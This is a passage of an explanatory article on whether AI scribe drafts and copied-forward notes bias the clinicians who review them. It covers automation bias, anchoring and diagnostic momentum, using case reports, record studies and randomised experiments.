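# Whether AI-drafted medical records steer the clinicians who review them

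## How a draft could influence the person who reviews it

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from the conversation. A clinician (a doctor or another professional who treats patients) reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Related software drafts replies to patients' online messages to their doctors. Once the clinician signs the note or sends the reply, the text counts as their own, but it is harder to tell how much of it is their own work, because they started from the software's selection of facts, order and tone.

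The worry that a draft could influence its reviewer predates AI, since doctors have long started new notes by copying old ones, including their mistakes. But an AI draft is new text about a visit that just took place, and it usually reads well, which may make it harder to doubt.

### From the visit to the signed note

In a visit without a scribe, the patient describes a problem, the clinician asks questions and examines the patient, and the two decide what to do. During the visit or afterwards, the clinician types a note into the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file that holds the patient's notes, results, orders and messages. The note usually has a history (what the patient reported), the examination findings, and an assessment and plan, which states what the clinician thinks is wrong and what will happen next. Other clinicians will rely on the note, often without having met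 the patient. US hospital rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) require the record to support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress, and require the person responsible for the service to authenticate each entry.

Writing the note is also part of the clinician's thinking, because the writer has to decide which complaint to put first, what to leave out, and whether to call the diagnosis "probable" or only "possible". Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), said in an interview quoted in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) that typing a note used to remind him, mid-sentence, of a question he hadn't asked. He suspects that writing is "more cognitively active than reading over a draft".

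When a clinician uses an AI scribe, the software first selects what goes into the note. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the usual product captures speech, converts it to a transcript, and generates a summary from the transcript, often following a template. Some products also pull in information from the existing record, attach clinical codes or write referral letters. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* describes the process at the Cleveland Clinic, where the patient consents to the recording and the draft then appears in the EHR for the clinician to review, edit and sign. KFF Health News followed a 30-minute visit in Pennsylvania. When it ended, the doctor could show the patient a summary already sorted into medical history, examination findings, and an assessment and treatment plan for rheumatoid arthritis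 and hot flashes.

An audio transcript of a visit omits some of what the clinician knows. It includes physical examination findings only if the doctor says them aloud, and it does not record a patient's wince or long silence.

A draft's influence also depends on when the clinician sees it. A scribe's draft arrives after the conversation, when the clinician has normally formed a view and may have told the patient what it is. A drafted reply to a message can appear before the clinician has thought about the question, so it probably has more room to influence them. However, the scribe's note may also influence whoever opens the record next, including the same doctor six months later, who may not remember the visit.

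### How many clinicians now work this way

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 73% of US hospitals reported using ambient documentation in 2025, and that 42% used AI to generate patient-portal messages. The figures come from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. They count hospitals rather than users, so a hospital with a handful of users counts the same as one where every doctor has an AI scribe.

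Counts of doctors are lower. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, 28% of physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024, though that category is broader than scribes. The share using AI to draft replies to portal messages was 19%, up from 9%. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that only 32% of scribe users across five US academic health systems turned the scribe on for more than half of their visits.

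British estimates of AI scribe use differ. Medical Economics cites a survey published in 2026 in which 40% of 598 general practitioners were using scribes. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners were using them in August 2025. Growth in use and differences in who chose to answer may each explain part of the gap.

### Why so much rests on the review

Hospitals expect these drafts to contain some mistakes, and they expect a clinician to catch them. Regulators also rely on clinicians to do this.

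The clearest case is Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is not a medical device if it only summarises a conversation for a clinician to review and edit before the summary enters the record. A product that saves its own transcripts without review, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them is a medical device. Classification depends on the product's intended purpose, so review alone does not exempt it, and a scribe that suggests diagnoses is a device even if a clinician reads every suggestion. Still, in all five of the MHRA's examples of unregulated products, a clinician checks the output.

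On the day the MHRA published that guidance, it and NHS England sent hospital leaders a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). The letter leaves users responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the software's output before anyone relies on it for care. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, among the risks for organisations to consider. This bias can weaken the human review that is meant to be the safeguard.

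The Texas Legislature requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to review all records created with it. In the American Medical Association's *Using health AI in the exam room*, Dr. Bryan, a physician, says that "100% of the responsibility is on the physician who signs the note".

The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors in Britain, objected to the MHRA's position. It argues that AI scribes do more than take dictation because they "identify, interpret and prioritise information", and that the resulting summary can affect diagnosis and treatment whatever the manufacturer says the product is for. The college also expects responsibility for errors and omissions to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and their employers. If the college is right, reviewers have to check whether a summary includes and emphasises the right information as well as whether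 it is accurate, and the first check is much less familiar to them.

Reviewers also may not read a draft closely. Medical Economics reports that UCSF has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it, and Wachter doubts that anyone stays fully attentive on the 50th draft after 49 perfect ones.

### Four biases in one patient's story

In an invented example, a woman of 58 tells her doctor that for two weeks she has felt a burning tightness in her chest, mostly after dinner but sometimes on the stairs. Her father had a heart attack at 50. Thinking aloud, the doctor says it could be reflux, stomach acid rising into the gullet. Tightness on the stairs can also mean angina, a sign that the heart muscle is short of blood, and suspected angina calls for prompt tests.

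Framing is the way a text selects, orders and words the facts, including which diagnosis it puts first and how certain it sounds. Suppose the scribe's draft opens with "burning chest discomfort after meals", mentions the stairs briefly further down, and heads the assessment "Reflux". All of that has some basis in the conversation. A draft that opened with tightness on the stairs and the father's heart attack would have just as good a basis, but it would suggest a heart problem instead.

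Anchoring means staying too close to the first piece of information received when later information should change the judgment. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, give the clinical example of a triage label, the category that staff assign to a patient on arrival. Suppose a woman's chest tightness has been recorded as "Reflux", and she phones two days later to say that it now comes on during a short walk. That should make the doctor suspect angina, but a doctor anchored on "Reflux" prescribes a stronger antacid. Martínez and Martínez also point out that an anchor can help when it is sound, such as the true frequency of a disease among similar patients.

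Diagnostic momentum occurs when a tentative diagnosis passes from one clinician or note to the next and comes to be treated as settled. For example, a doctor says a woman's symptoms "could be reflux", but the signed note has only "Reflux". A colleague who sees her the following week writes "known reflux". By the time she reaches an emergency department, the diagnosis looks like established history, although nobody has added any evidence for it.

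Automation bias has two forms: acting on a machine's errors and missing what the machine left out. If the draft also falsely states "no symptoms on exertion" and doesn't mention the father, a doctor who signs it because they trust the software has made both mistakes. The same doctor might well have questioned the note if a medical student had written it.

The biases overlap, and a single signature can involve all of them.

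### What a draft can change

The biases describe how people go wrong. Studies can more easily observe the results, and for a reviewer of drafts there are four worth keeping apart:

1. A false statement goes uncaught. "No symptoms on exertion" stays in the signed note.
2. An omission goes unnoticed. The father's heart attack never reaches the record.
3. The framing passes through. The doctor fixes the false sentence and adds the father, but the note still leads with meals and "Reflux".
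4. A decision about care changes. The doctor prescribes an antacid, and would have ordered heart tests without the draft.

False statements, omissions and framing differ in how hard they are to catch. A reader who remembers the visit can notice a false statement in the draft. To find an omission, the reader has to remember what was left out or go back to the recording. Framing may contain no error, so checking each sentence against the transcript would not catch it.

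One of these effects can occur without the others. If the doctor ordered the heart tests before the draft existed, a bad note does no harm to that day's care, though it can still mislead the next reader. A doctor can also correct every error in the text and still come away slightly more confident that the problem is reflux. Evidence that clinicians miss mistakes in drafts therefore does not by itself show that drafts change treatment.

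### Telling influence from agreement

Suppose a doctor signs a draft diagnosis of "Reflux" without changing it. The draft may have persuaded the doctor, or the doctor may have already thought the patient had reflux and would have typed the same thing. With an AI scribe, the software took the diagnosis from the doctor's own remark, so the doctor may have influenced the draft.

A low edit rate (the share of a draft's words that the reviewer changed before signing) can result from excellent drafts or from reviewers who barely looked at them, so counting edits does not show whether a draft influenced its reviewer.

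To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know what clinicians would have concluded on their own. Martínez and Martínez describe a similar problem in an experiment in which patients suggested a diagnosis to their physicians. The experimenters had not recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand, so nobody could tell whether the suggestion had changed an existing judgment or introduced a hypothesis that the physicians then tried to support. Martínez and Martínez recommend varying whether clinicians form hypotheses before or after the suggestion, and adding a control group that receives no suggestion. They proposed these methods to distinguish two biases, but the methods can also distinguish a draft's influence from a clinician's independent agreement with it.

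The equivalent for AI drafts is a no-draft comparison, in which one group does the same task without seeing a draft. Assignment to the groups should be random. At UCSF, according to Wachter, some physicians tried a scribe, caught errors and decided they could not trust it. Comparing doctors who kept using the scribe with those who quit would mix the effect of the drafts with differences in temperament between the two groups.

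The measure of influence is then a subtraction:

Influence = share of reviewers whose judgment matches the draft after seeing it − share whose judgment matches the draft without seeing it

Right and wrong drafts need separate calculations, as this example with invented numbers shows. Researchers give the case of the woman with chest tightness to 300 clinicians, randomly split into three groups of 100, and ask each to choose between heart tests, which are the right answer, and treatment for reflux.

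| Group (invented numbers) | Chose heart tests | Chose reflux treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 70 | 30 |
| Right draft, which favours heart tests | 88 | 12 |
| Wrong draft, which favours reflux | 46 | 54 |

Among clinicians who saw the wrong draft, 54% agreed with it and chose reflux. Without a draft, 30% chose reflux, so the wrong draft raised that share by 24 percentage points. The right draft raised the share of correct answers by 18 points, from 70% to 88%. Most of the clinicians who agreed with the right draft would therefore have answered correctly without it.

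Averaging the two effects gives 21 points, which measures how much drafts sway reviewers but not whether patients benefit. That depends on how often the drafts are right. If nine in ten are right, the hypothetical clinicians make about 14 more correct choices per 100 cases than they would alone (0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 24 = 13.8). If only half are right, they make 3 fewer. They break even when about 57% of drafts are right. So a reviewer can be quite suggestible and still do better with drafts than without them, as long as the drafts are right often enough and the extra mistakes are no more serious than the ones avoided.

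The subtraction gives a net figure. If a draft persuades ten clinicians and irritates ten others into choosing the opposite answer, the result is zero. A negative result would mean that reviewers, on balance, moved away from the draft.

Some studies have no comparison group, so their rate of agreement gives only an upper limit on the draft's influence. In the example, that limit is 54 points and the true value is 24. How far the limit exceeds the true value depends on the kind of effect. Hardly any clinician working alone would enter the same wrong drug dose as a draft, so when reviewers approve such an error, nearly all of the agreement is due to the draft's influence. When a draft omits something, the share due to influence is less clear, because clinicians who write their own notes also leave things out.

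## Copied-forward notes and the errors they carry

Doctors can start a new note from the text of an earlier one, which is called copy-forward, or copy and paste a passage from anywhere in the record. They then have much the same job as the reviewer of an AI draft, because both have to find what is wrong or out of date in a note that already looks finished.

### The embolism that never happened

In *Sloppy and Paste*, Hirschtick (2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with new chest pain. The emergency doctor opened his electronic record and found "PE" under past medical history. Doctors use those letters for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, so the doctor suspected another one. After tests ruled out a heart problem, the doctor ordered a chest CT scan and went to explain it to the patient, who said he had never had a clot or taken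 blood thinners.

The doctor went back through the record and found that the false history was several years old and was also on the problem list, the running summary of a patient's conditions. The letters "PE" had first appeared nearly a decade earlier, when they clearly meant "physical examination". Somebody had probably copied them into the past medical history, and later authors carried them forward. The man came to no harm, and his record now includes a line saying that he never had a pulmonary embolism.

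The person who first pasted the letters could have read the words around them in the original note. Any later author who saw the patient could have asked him about the clot, which is how the mistake was finally discovered. The person who updated the problem list could have looked for a scan or a prescription for blood thinners, since the record of a treated embolism normally includes both. These checks are easy, but once the entry appeared in several notes, doctors had little reason to try them because several colleagues seemed to have done so already.

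Copied notes can make a diagnosis look better confirmed than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of similar patients have had an embolism, and that a doctor who asks afresh records one for 90% of the patients who had it and 5% of those who did not. One such note raises the probability of a real embolism from 2% to about 27%. Three notes by doctors who each asked independently raise it to more than 99%. If the second and third doctors copied the first, the probability stays at about 27%, because they added no information. In both cases, the reader sees three entries with different dates and signatures.

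Hirschtick worries that the error may return, since many entries in the record list the embolism and only one corrects it. A colleague could reintroduce it by copying from the wrong note.

### Six days of the same examination

The second case, which ended much worse, comes from *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* on PSNet, a patient-safety website funded by the US government. A 38-year-old man arrived at hospital confused after a motorcycle crash and slowly regained consciousness over the following days. From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes contained an identical physical examination, which the software had filled in from an earlier note each time.

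| Hospital day | Surgical team's notes | Elsewhere in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Moves all extremities" | |
| 6 | Same text | MRI report: minimal blood or fluid around the spinal cord in the neck, no pressure on the cord |
| 7 | Same text | Nurse: he pulls his legs away from a stimulus |
| 8 | Same text | Nurse: he does not pull his legs away |
| 9 | Same text | Nurse: he cannot move either leg but can feel them, "team aware" |
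| 10 | Same text | |
| 13 | | Second MRI: a large epidural haematoma (a pool of blood outside the membrane around the cord) is compressing the cord |

Surgeons operated urgently to relieve the pressure. Six months later the man still had almost complete paralysis below the base of his neck.

Unlike the embolism, "moves all extremities" was probably correct on day 5 and went out of date while the text stayed the same. The team could have caught the change on any morning by asking the man to move his legs. They could also have followed up the small collection in the MRI report, which no progress note mentioned, or read the nurses' entries from day 8 onwards. Anyone who read only the doctors' notes saw six matching examinations and would have thought he had been stable for six days.

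It is less clear that copying caused the delay. In a commentary on the case, Scott MacDonald, a physician at UC Davis Health, notes that the nurse may never have passed on the finding, or may have told a different team. Nurses' notes are also hard to find in many record systems. MacDonald cites an analysis of access logs in which senior doctors and trainees viewed fewer than 20% of them. The copied text may also partly reflect missing examinations. If the surgeons did not examine the man's legs, a freshly typed "moves all extremities" would have been just as false.

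### How a statement hardens as it moves

The embolism case shows that diagnostic momentum can start without even a tentative diagnosis, since no doctor had ever suspected a clot. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017) collects cases from the literature, some of which show that other information in a note can come to be treated as fact in the same way.

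In one case, a chemotherapy patient who had previously had a pulmonary embolism came into hospital with diarrhoea and dehydration. The admission note specified heparin, a blood thinner, to prevent another clot, but nobody ordered it. After the patient moved to a different service, doctors copied the statement forward for five days, presumably believing that the patient was getting the drug. The patient had a new embolism shortly after discharge.

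In another case, the first note on an infant with fever and a rash recorded no exposure to tuberculosis, although the child had recently travelled to a country where the disease is common. Clinicians copied that line from note to note through two weeks of visits, until an emergency department diagnosed tuberculous meningitis.

Momentum can also build without a handover between clinicians. Tsou and colleagues describe a family doctor who pasted the same assessment and plan into the notes of 12 visits over two years. The patient, whom an emergency department had sent for a heart stress test, died of a heart attack, and the doctor was liable.

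### How much of the record is copied

Tsou and colleagues reviewed 51 publications and reported that 66% to 90% of clinicians routinely copy text. The two figures come from different groups who were asked different questions. The lower figure is the share of medical students at Northwestern University who said they copied their own notes frequently or nearly always. The higher one is the share of doctors who said they used copy and paste for daily hospital notes, and 78% said they did so most of the time or almost always.

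Results from studies of actual notes vary even more, partly because researchers define copying differently. In the same review, Edwards and colleagues found copied material in 10.8% of 239 outpatient notes. Thornton and colleagues found it in 82% of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) in an intensive care unit, counting a note only if at least a fifth of its text matched another document.

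Newer record systems log where each character came from, so researchers can measure copying directly. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, a conference abstract on the UCSF study, describes 23,630 notes that 460 students, residents and hospital doctors wrote on general medical wards. According to ECRI (2017), a patient-safety organisation, the published results showed that 18% of the text in a typical note was typed by hand, 46% was copied, and 36% was imported, which covers templates and automatic entries such as laboratory results. Residents copied the most and typed the least.

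The largest study, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022), analysed all of the roughly 104 million notes that the University of Pennsylvania's health system produced for adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program checked every run of ten consecutive words in each note and marked it as duplicate if it had already appeared in that patient's record. It marked 50.1% of all the text, and 45.9% of the duplicated text matched a note by a different author. The share of duplicate text rose from 33% in notes from 2015 to 54% in notes from 2020.

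Duplicate text includes repeated template wording as well as copied text. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) measured both duplication and copying at Oregon Health & Science University clinics. In 2018, 58.8% of the median note was identical to the same author's previous note on the patient. But clinicians had copied only 14.7% of the text on average, while templates supplied 55.9%. The Pennsylvania figure therefore doesn't measure how many judgments clinicians carried forward, because much of the repetition may be headings and stock phrases.

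None of these studies checked whether the repeated text was correct. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) checked this for an intensive care unit at the Oregon hospital. A single reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 randomly chosen notes by residents with orders, drug records and scan reports. The reviewer found 521 errors, most of them in the assessment and plan, and 86% of the notes had at least one.

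Of the errors, 61% were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. These may not come from copying, since doctors who type their notes leave things out too, and the reviewer did not check typed text for comparison. Copying is most clearly linked to the 58 errors that Grattan and colleagues call temporal, meaning statements that had gone out of date, like the crash patient's examination. These were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text, while omissions and false statements were not.

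### Where the 2.6% comes from

Only two of the publications that Tsou and colleagues reviewed reported a relationship between copying and clinical outcomes. *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013), one of the two, is the source of the claim that copying contributed to 2.6% of errors in a study of missed diagnoses.

Singh and colleagues ran a computer search of 212,165 primary care visits made in the year from October 2006 at a Veterans Affairs facility and a private health system. The search picked out patients who had an unplanned hospital stay, or came back for other care, within 14 days of a visit. Doctors then read 1,343 of those records, plus 614 from visits that neither event followed. They counted a diagnostic error if the clinician at the first visit had enough information to make or pursue the right diagnosis but did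 not. They found 190 errors, and a second reviewer confirmed each one.

The 2.6% then comes from two steps:

- In 7.4% of the 190 errors, which is 14 cases, the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit.
- In 35.7% of those 14, which is 5 cases, the reviewers judged that copying mistakes contributed to the error.

The 2.6% figure is five out of 190 confirmed diagnostic errors, not a rate per visit, per patient or per copied note. Tsou and colleagues describe the 190 as errors that sent patients back for unplanned care, which is nearly right, but 13 of them came from visits with no such return.

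With only five cases, chance alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Singh and colleagues did not report how often clinicians copied notes in visits without an error, so nobody can say whether copying was more common when the diagnosis went wrong. The visits also took place almost two decades ago.

In 29 of the 190 cases, however, the study's reviewers blamed a failure to review earlier documentation. By their count, clinicians erred by neglecting the old record almost six times as often as by pasting from it badly.

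*EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety* (Dean, 2018) misreports this figure, saying that the expert reviewers attributed "more than 35% of the errors" to copying mistakes. That percentage is five of the 14 cases, but Dean applies it to all 190 errors, which would make about 68.

In the other outcome study, by Turchin and colleagues, patients with diabetes reached their blood-sugar target sooner when their doctors recorded newly worded advice on diet and exercise, while copied advice made no difference. One plausible explanation is that doctors never gave some of the copied advice.

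### Why clinicians keep copying

*Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (Corby, 2025) reports interviews with 22 clinicians and students at the Oregon centre, all volunteers from an earlier survey. Every participant said that copying can increase errors, but they used it anyway, mostly for lack of time. One called it "a survival mechanism", another "a necessary evil", and one faculty member admitted to copying more on busier days. Several felt guilty about it. The interviews help explain why clinicians copy, but a sample of 22 volunteers from one institution is weak evidence of how common those reasons are.

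Copying is easier to defend than this guilt suggests. A patient's past operations and allergies don't change from one day to the next, and retyping them daily creates new chances for mistakes. Corby's interviewees made that point about radiology reports, where the exact wording matters. If the man with chest pain had really had an embolism, the entry copied through his record for years would have been valuable to the emergency doctor.

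Steinkamp and colleagues call duplication a rational response to badly designed software. The record system makes clinicians write a separate note for every encounter, so a fact that nobody repeats soon becomes hard to find among newer notes. Copying keeps it where the next reader will look, but it also makes notes longer, and facts are hard to find in long notes too.

In the survey behind the 90% figure, 82% of doctors said copying should continue, and according to PSNet's summary, respondents did not report that it harmed patient care overall. Doctors can also revise what they copy. In a small study of a veterans' hospital by Weir and colleagues, included in Tsou and colleagues' review, nearly 90% of copied notes had substantial edits, and only 6 of 372 were carried forward unchanged.

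Whether copying notes forward saves time is less certain than the people who do it believe. Grattan and colleagues cite research in outpatient clinics in which copying did not help doctors finish their notes sooner. That may be because busier doctors copy more, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about whether copying saves an individual doctor time.

### Did the copied diagnosis change anyone's mind?

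Neither the prevalence studies nor the case reports show whether copied text changes clinicians' decisions. Prevalence studies measure how much text is duplicated, but half of a record can be duplicated without changing any reader's decision. Grattan and colleagues looked for errors in copied text, but they state that they did not study the clinical significance of what they found.

PSNet describes a 56-year-old man whose record listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy. The entries had been there for several years when a doctor new to the practice noticed them, and staff worked out that they belonged to the patient's wife. No clinician can have read that history attentively and believed it. The case is good evidence that people sign notes without checking them, but it is also evidence that a false statement can stay in a record for years without influencing anyone.

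Case reports at least trace a decision, but journals and safety websites publish the cases in which something went wrong or nearly did, so a copied diagnosis that a doctor corrected at the next visit rarely appears. The reports also lack a comparison case in which the clinician didn't see the copied text. According to Hirschtick, the emergency doctor did become more suspicious after reading "PE". But chest pain without a heart problem is a common reason to look for a clot, and the doctor might have ordered the same scan if the history had been blank.

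### What changes when the text is new

An alert reader can spot signs of a copied error, such as wording that stays the same from note to note and details that have gone out of date. The emergency doctor could follow "PE" back through almost ten years of notes because nobody had changed the letters. In one case that Tsou and colleagues mention, for five and a half weeks the notes on a comatose patient placed him on the second day after surgery. Some record systems also log which characters a clinician pasted, and Tsou and colleagues recommend making copied text easy to identify.

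An AI draft is newly worded each time, so it leaves no such trail. If the existing record listed "PE" under past medical history, a scribe that also draws on that record could reasonably write "history of pulmonary embolism", and a later draft might use "previous blood clot in the lung". Both phrases would repeat the wrong entry while removing the ambiguous abbreviation that revealed the mistake. The ten-word test that Steinkamp and colleagues used would probably find no duplication, since it detects only exact matches. To a human reader, the differently worded statements would look even more like independent observations than copies do.

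People who reword a text can also change its meaning without readers noticing. Hirschtick wrote that the emergency doctor ordered a CT scan and then learned from the patient that there had been no embolism. Dean wrote that the patient "received an unnecessary CT scan", but Hirschtick never says that the scan took place. A reader would have to open the original to notice the difference.

On the other hand, a scribe works mainly from what people said at today's visit, which a copied note lacks. MacDonald suggests that developers could stop scribes from recording findings that nobody said aloud. With that safeguard, a scribe at the crash patient's bedside would not have written "moves all extremities" on day 9 unless somebody had said it. MacDonald also expects the time saved to allow a proper review, but warns that language models sometimes invent details.

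Old errors can also enter the note through the conversation. A doctor who has just read the chart may say "with your previous embolism", and the scribe will record it as part of the visit. The patient may object, as the man with chest pain did, unless they are confused or unconscious.

As of 2025, Corby knew of no study that had measured whether scribes reduce copying. Research on scribes had been limited to outpatient clinics, while interviewees described copying as the backbone of hospital notes. Scribes won't necessarily replace copying, because once a clinician has signed an AI-drafted note, the next author can copy it forward like any other.

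## A diagnosis written down before the doctor sees the patient

In the case reports on copied notes, nobody knows what the same doctor would have done without the misleading entry. Emergency departments offer a closer comparison because a nurse writes a few words about each patient before the doctor arrives, and only some of those notes include a diagnosis.

### Two ways to write "short of breath"

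*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) studied visits to the emergency departments of US Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2011 to 2018. When a patient arrives, a triage nurse asks what is wrong and fills in a field called "Patient Visit Reason". For a breathless patient, the nurse may write "SOB", for shortness of breath, or "SOB/CHF", which adds congestive heart failure. In this condition, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the body.

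All 108,019 visits in the study were by patients already diagnosed with heart failure, so a doctor who read "CHF" in the field learned nothing about the patient's history that wasn't elsewhere in the record. The field mentioned heart failure in 4,392 visits (4.1%).

Heart failure often causes breathlessness in these patients, but a pulmonary embolism can too. Ly and colleagues examined whether doctors tested for an embolism less often when the nurse had named heart failure. They counted any of four tests: a blood test called D-dimer, a chest CT scan with contrast, a scan that compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs, and an ultrasound of the legs, where many clots start. They also counted BNP tests, which doctors use to look for worsening heart failure by measuring a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. They left out patients who had recently filled a prescription for blood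 thinners, because some might already have been receiving treatment for a clot.

Doctors differ in how readily they order scans. If those who order them most readily happened to work with nurses who rarely write diagnoses, labelled patients would get fewer scans even if every doctor ignored the label. The researchers therefore compared each doctor's labelled visits with the same doctor's unlabelled ones. They also adjusted for differences between the patients, including age, pulse, oxygen level, previous clots, recent surgery, cancer, lung disease, and the duration and severity of the heart failure.

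| Adjusted result | Field names heart failure | Field does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time to the test, among those tested | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | +15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
| BNP test | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
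| Embolism found within 30 days of the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

Doctors tested labelled patients for embolism about a third less often, and took longer to do it. But after 30 days, embolism had been found in about the same share of each group. Ly and colleagues infer that labelled patients had emboli just as often but that their doctors found them later, which they call consistent with anchoring.

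### The missing emboli

F. Perry Wilson, a physician at Yale, worked through the raw counts in a commentary. In the emergency department, doctors found 2 of the 43 emboli diagnosed within 30 days among the labelled patients, and 231 of the 1,081 among the others. If all of those emboli were present at the visit, doctors missed 95% of them in the labelled group and 79% in the other.

If doctors had found emboli at the same rate in the labelled group as in the unlabelled group, they would have found about ten instead of two. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, but it amounts to only about eight patients.

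The assumption that the emboli were already there at the visit matters more. Some must have formed later. The labelled patients had more severe heart failure, with an average of 0.9 hospital stays for it in the previous year, compared with 0.5 for the other patients. Both heart failure and time in a hospital bed make clots more likely. The labelled patients may have had fewer emboli on arrival but more in the following weeks, which could produce the same total after 30 days. The researchers adjusted for earlier hospital stays, but not for what happened to patients after they left the emergency department.

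The share of tests that found an embolism also raises doubts about the anchoring explanation. By Wilson's count, doctors found emboli in 2 of the 360 labelled patients they tested (0.6%), compared with 1.7% of the 13,886 unlabelled patients they tested. If the label had simply made doctors more reluctant to test, they should have kept testing the patients who looked most likely to have an embolism, and a larger share of those tests should have been positive. The smaller share is what one would expect if labelled patients really had fewer emboli at the time. But at the 1.7% rate, only about six labelled patients would have tested positive, so the difference may be luck.

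The delays are also hard to interpret. An embolism that a ward doctor found a few hours after admission counts as missed in the emergency department, just like one found three weeks later. Ly and colleagues did not report how long the delays were, and they do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

### Why the nurse wrote it

Patients whom nurses labelled "CHF" were less likely than the others to have each of two signs that would make a doctor think of an embolism. Of the labelled patients, 13.7% had a heart rate above 100, against 21.2% of the others, and 7.1% had low oxygen, against 12.7%. Adjusting for these and other recorded differences narrowed the gap in testing only slightly, from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points.

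However, researchers can adjust only for what their data contain, and Ly and colleagues list several things missing from theirs. These include coughing up blood and signs of a clot in the leg, which suggest an embolism, and swelling in both legs, which doctors may take as a sign of heart failure. The nurse may also know that a patient comes in every few months with the same problem. A nurse might write "CHF" because both ankles are swollen, and the doctor might decide against a CT scan for the same reason. Both would be responding sensibly to the patient, and the label would not have influenced the doctor's decision.

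The researchers base their reply on the 30-day result. If the nurses had noticed something that made an embolism unlikely, emboli should have been less common among labelled patients. The confidence interval extends to a rate about a fifth lower than in the unlabelled group, but doctors tested labelled patients about a third less often. Unrecorded signs could therefore justify some of the drop in testing but probably not all of it, if the emboli found later were there from the start.

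The other alternative that Ly and colleagues raise, and accept they cannot rule out, is patient cueing. A patient may tell the nurse "it's my heart failure again" and then tell the doctor the same thing, and the doctor may follow that suggestion without looking at the triage field. An early suggestion would still have swayed the doctor, but the remedy they propose, showing doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis, would achieve little if the patient supplies the diagnosis at the bedside. AI scribes present the same difficulty, because a diagnosis in the draft may be one that the doctor has already heard the patient suggest.

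Even if the label caused the whole gap, that would mean only about 200 missing tests across 104 facilities in eight years. Ly and colleagues expect anchoring to explain only a small part of delayed diagnosis.

### A heart attack introduced as a clot

Aberegg and Graham questioned whether anchoring was the right explanation. In their reply, *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) conceded, according to its summary, that earlier anchoring research had used numbers as anchors and that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful. Two randomised experiments of roughly that kind had already been published, with different results.

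In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021), Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues had participants assess a mannequin in a simulated emergency department. An experienced physician voiced the patient, who was having a simulated heart attack. When a participant asked why he had come, the patient said his family doctor had sent him and gave one of three randomly assigned reasons: the doctor suspected a heart attack, suspected a pulmonary embolism, or simply considered it a medical emergency.

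The rest of his answers followed one script. He had a pressing pain behind the breastbone that spread to his left elbow and neck, and he had no swollen leg, recent operation or earlier clot. He mentioned these facts only if the participant asked. Participants had four minutes, or five if he had mentioned an embolism, so that they had time to check for one.

In a study of 156 medical students, 92% of those who heard no diagnosis recognised the heart attack, as did 94% of those who heard the right diagnosis but only 27% of those who heard that it was an embolism. Meyer and colleagues accepted any answer that included a heart attack as a possibility, so almost three-quarters of the misled students did not mention it. Of the misled students, 60% diagnosed an embolism, compared with 2% of those who heard no diagnosis, so the suggestion raised that share by 58 percentage points.

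The researchers then ran the experiment with 44 physicians. Of those who heard no diagnosis, 95% recognised the heart attack, compared with 65% of those who heard "embolism". About a quarter of the misled physicians accepted the embolism diagnosis, but 91% of the whole misled group either recognised the heart attack or ordered a full electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity that would most likely have revealed it. Only 54% of the misled students did either. The trial stopped early because a planned check had already found a large enough difference in diagnoses, and trials that stop for this reason tend to overstate effects.

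### Interns who resisted the referral letter

In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues also varied whether a family doctor had suggested a diagnosis, this time in writing. Dutch medical interns diagnosed six invented patients from referral letters. For each intern, two letters gave only the main complaint, two added the correct diagnosis and two added a plausible wrong one. For example, a letter about a patient with a twisted ovary might ask about abdominal pain, ovarian torsion (the correct diagnosis) or appendicitis.

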